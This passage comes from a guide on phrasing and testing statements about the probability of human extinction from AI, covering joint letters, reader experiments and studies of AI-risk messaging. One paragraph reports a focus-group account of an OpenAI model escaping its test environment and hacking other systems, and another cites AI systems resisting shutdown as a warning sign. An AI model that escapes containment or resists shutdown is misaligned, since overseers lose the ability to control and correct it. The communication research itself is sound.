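The number is much safer here, as long as the speaker states any assumptions behind it. For example, a speaker might mean that the chance of extinction is 25% if developers build superintelligence. Readers who aren't told about that condition will think the speaker's estimate of the total risk is higher than it is.

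The mixed version states both outcomes, so readers can't easily conclude that the speaker expects extinction or dismisses it. But opponents can quote either half alone. The headline "Humanity will probably survive, says leading AI critic" would be accurate but misleading, because it omits the risk of extinction.

### A speaker who will not estimate

Someone without an estimate can still choose how much to tell readers:

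- "I can't say how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, but I can't rule it out."
- "Other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 range from about 0.1% to 25%. I don't know which is closest."
- "I have no estimate of my own. Others range from about 0.1% to 25%, and I would start to worry much more if AI systems began to resist being shut down outside tests."

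Readers of the first version may supply a figure themselves, and "can't rule it out" could divide them as widely as "possible" does.

The second version gives readers some numbers, but a few will take the midpoint, about 12.5%, and attribute it to the speaker. Some estimates also fall outside the range, so "about" and "range from" overstate the agreement. The third version has the same weakness, but it adds what evidence would matter, which the speaker does know. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, and it would probably prefer the third version too, because a speaker who names a warning sign has at least said something that can be checked against events.

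### A letter with many signatories

Suppose 100 people want to sign a joint letter. Ten of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 20 at 1%, 40 at 5%, 20 at 20% and ten at 50%. The organisers should collect these figures privately before anyone discusses the text. Otherwise the signatories may agree on a phrase without realising that they disagree about the odds, as the members of Kent's board did.

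The signatories could summarize their estimates in one sentence, "Seventy of us put the chance at 5% or more, and ten of us put it at 0.1%." This gives a fairer picture than the range or an average. "Our estimates run from 0.1% to 50%" is honest, but it invites the headline "Experts put the risk of AI extinction at up to 50%", although only a tenth of the signatories chose 50%. An average isn't much better, because the mean is about 11%, nearly half of which comes from the ten people at 50%, while the median is 5%.

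A shared minimum is simpler: "Each of us puts the chance at 0.1% or more." Everyone can sign that, but readers may take 0.1% as the group's estimate, which is far below what the people at 20% and 50% believe. Raising the minimum to 1% would lose ten signatories, and raising it to 5% would lose 30. The organisers would have to decide whether a stronger claim is worth having fewer signatories.

Every signatory might accept a priority claim, such as "Governments should make preventing human extinction from AI a priority", but it leaves readers to guess the probability of extinction. The organisers can limit the guessing by using the claim as the text of the letter and publishing the signatories' anonymous estimates beneath it. Journalists who ask "How likely do you think it is?" would then get the same answer from every signatory, which is better than 100 improvised ones. If signatories won't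 allow even anonymous publication, the organisers should at least prepare a sentence saying that the signatories' estimates differ widely.

### A small test before publication

Writers are poor judges of their own sentences because they know what they meant. A simple experiment can show what other people understand. The writer prepares two or more versions, and a computer randomly assigns each reader to one. Readers should see only that version, because those who compare versions will notice differences they would otherwise miss.

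Each reader then answers three questions:

1. What probability do you think the writer had in mind?
2. How concerned does this statement make you?
3. What, if anything, does the writer want people to do?

The first question should be about the writer's belief, not the reader's. Readers should be able to type any figure, including decimals or "1 in 1,000". Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges with labels, such as "5–20% (unlikely)". That made their survey quick to complete, but in a test of wording, readers would learn from the labels which numbers go with which words, and that is what the writer wants to measure.

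The third question works best with a blank box for the answer. Asking whether people agree with the call for action is a weaker test, because people agree easily. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". Another group ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

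The number of readers depends on how much their answers vary and how small a difference the writer wants to detect. In the second climate experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's answers for "unlikely" was about 17 percentage points. For two versions, the number of readers needed for each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference to detect. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that two versions with the same average reading would appear to differ in only one test out of 20. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. With *s* = 17 and *d* = 5,

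*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 289 / 25 ≈ 181

So the writer needs about 180 readers per version, or 360 for two. With three versions there are three pairs to compare, which raises the chance of a false alarm. A standard correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by three, which raises the requirement to about 240 readers per version. With 180 readers, the average for a single version is accurate to within about 2.5 points.

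Differences in concern are harder to detect. In the fifth climate experiment, the largest gap in average concern between two wordings was 0.16 points, with a standard deviation of nearly 1. By the same formula, reliably detecting such a gap would take almost 600 readers per version, and the experiment had about 200. It found no significant difference, but wording could still have a small effect on concern.

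A five-point difference is also far too coarse for the speaker whose estimate is 0.4%. If readers take a version to mean 5%, their figure is only 4.6 points too high, but it overstates the risk more than twelvefold. For very small probabilities, the writer should compare figures by ratio instead, for example by counting how many readers give a figure between half and double the intended one.

The writer should test the statement in the form most people will see, even if that is a headline or a cropped screenshot. Volunteers from an online panel are good enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding, but a warning meant for legislators should be tested on at least a few of their staff.

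### Experiments on AI risk messages

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the likelihood wording in a statement about human extinction from AI and asked readers what probability the speaker meant. Several studies have tested other aspects of such messages.

The largest study is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read either no headlines or five headlines on one topic: AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The catastrophe headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, an effect that critics of extinction warnings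 had feared.

That is useful to a writer worried about crowding out other problems. But in the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which merges "will" with "could". They recognised that this might mix different judgements and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. They also ran the experiments in the first half of 2024, before AI extinction became such a prominent subject.

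Changing a text's style may matter less than changing its content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans read articles about AI. Some articles described AI systems as though they were people, for example by saying that they "think", and others described the same systems in neutral terms. The wording had little or no effect on most of the opinions measured.

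A separate group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they viewed its effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI. This part of the study compared the same people before and after reading, so it can't rule out other causes of the change. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, so the remaining participants had read the articles more carefully than most people read a social media post.

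The Harvard survey is closer to a statement test in one respect, because it had separate questions about probability and priority. Its 89 participants answered before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. The median answer for probability rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Agreement with the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* rose only from 93% to 96%, since nearly everyone already agreed. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, there was no comparison group, and Soares was one of the two researchers.

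Who delivers a warning may also affect how people receive it. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the script replaced those warnings with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

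This supports the advice to state a basis, and suggests that a concrete event may work better than a famous name. The evidence is weak, though, because Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random and the second script also differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

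Trippenbach and colleagues randomised which messages people saw. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The answers show which of the 18 messages motivated people most. But a message can motivate people because they have misread it, so the answers can't show whether readers understood the extinction messages as their writers intended.

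Writers with a mainly technical audience could adapt the survey design in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One passage, a news article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction, served as a baseline. Writers could replace the passages with versions of a single sentence to run the kind of test described above.

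### Signs that a statement has failed

Even a tested statement can be misreported when other people quote it. For example, a headline may change "could" to "will", as in "AI will kill us all, scientists warn". A single careless headline proves little, but if several outlets make the same change, the original sentence probably did not include a likelihood.

Headline writers can also attach a number to the wrong verb. Tom's Hardware's headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the probability with "could", as the BBC headline about Hubinger did. Hubinger's two sentences would have been much harder to garble if he had written them as one, such as "I think there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade".

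A second sign is that readers disagree widely about the number. If a tenth of them think the speaker meant 5% or less and another tenth think 60% or more, at least a fifth have misunderstood a speaker who meant 25%, even if the average answer is 25%. This can show up in the test before publication, or later in replies and news reports. The usual remedy is to give a figure, such as "about 25%", alongside the original phrase if the writer wants to keep it.

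In a joint letter, the clearest sign is that signatories disown what most readers take the letter to mean. For example, a journalist asks one of them about the "40% risk" in the letter, and the signatory replies that they never believed that. Organisers can prevent much of this by sending all signatories the results of the reader test before the letter goes out and asking, "Most readers think this letter means that the risk is about 40%. Are you still willing to sign it?"
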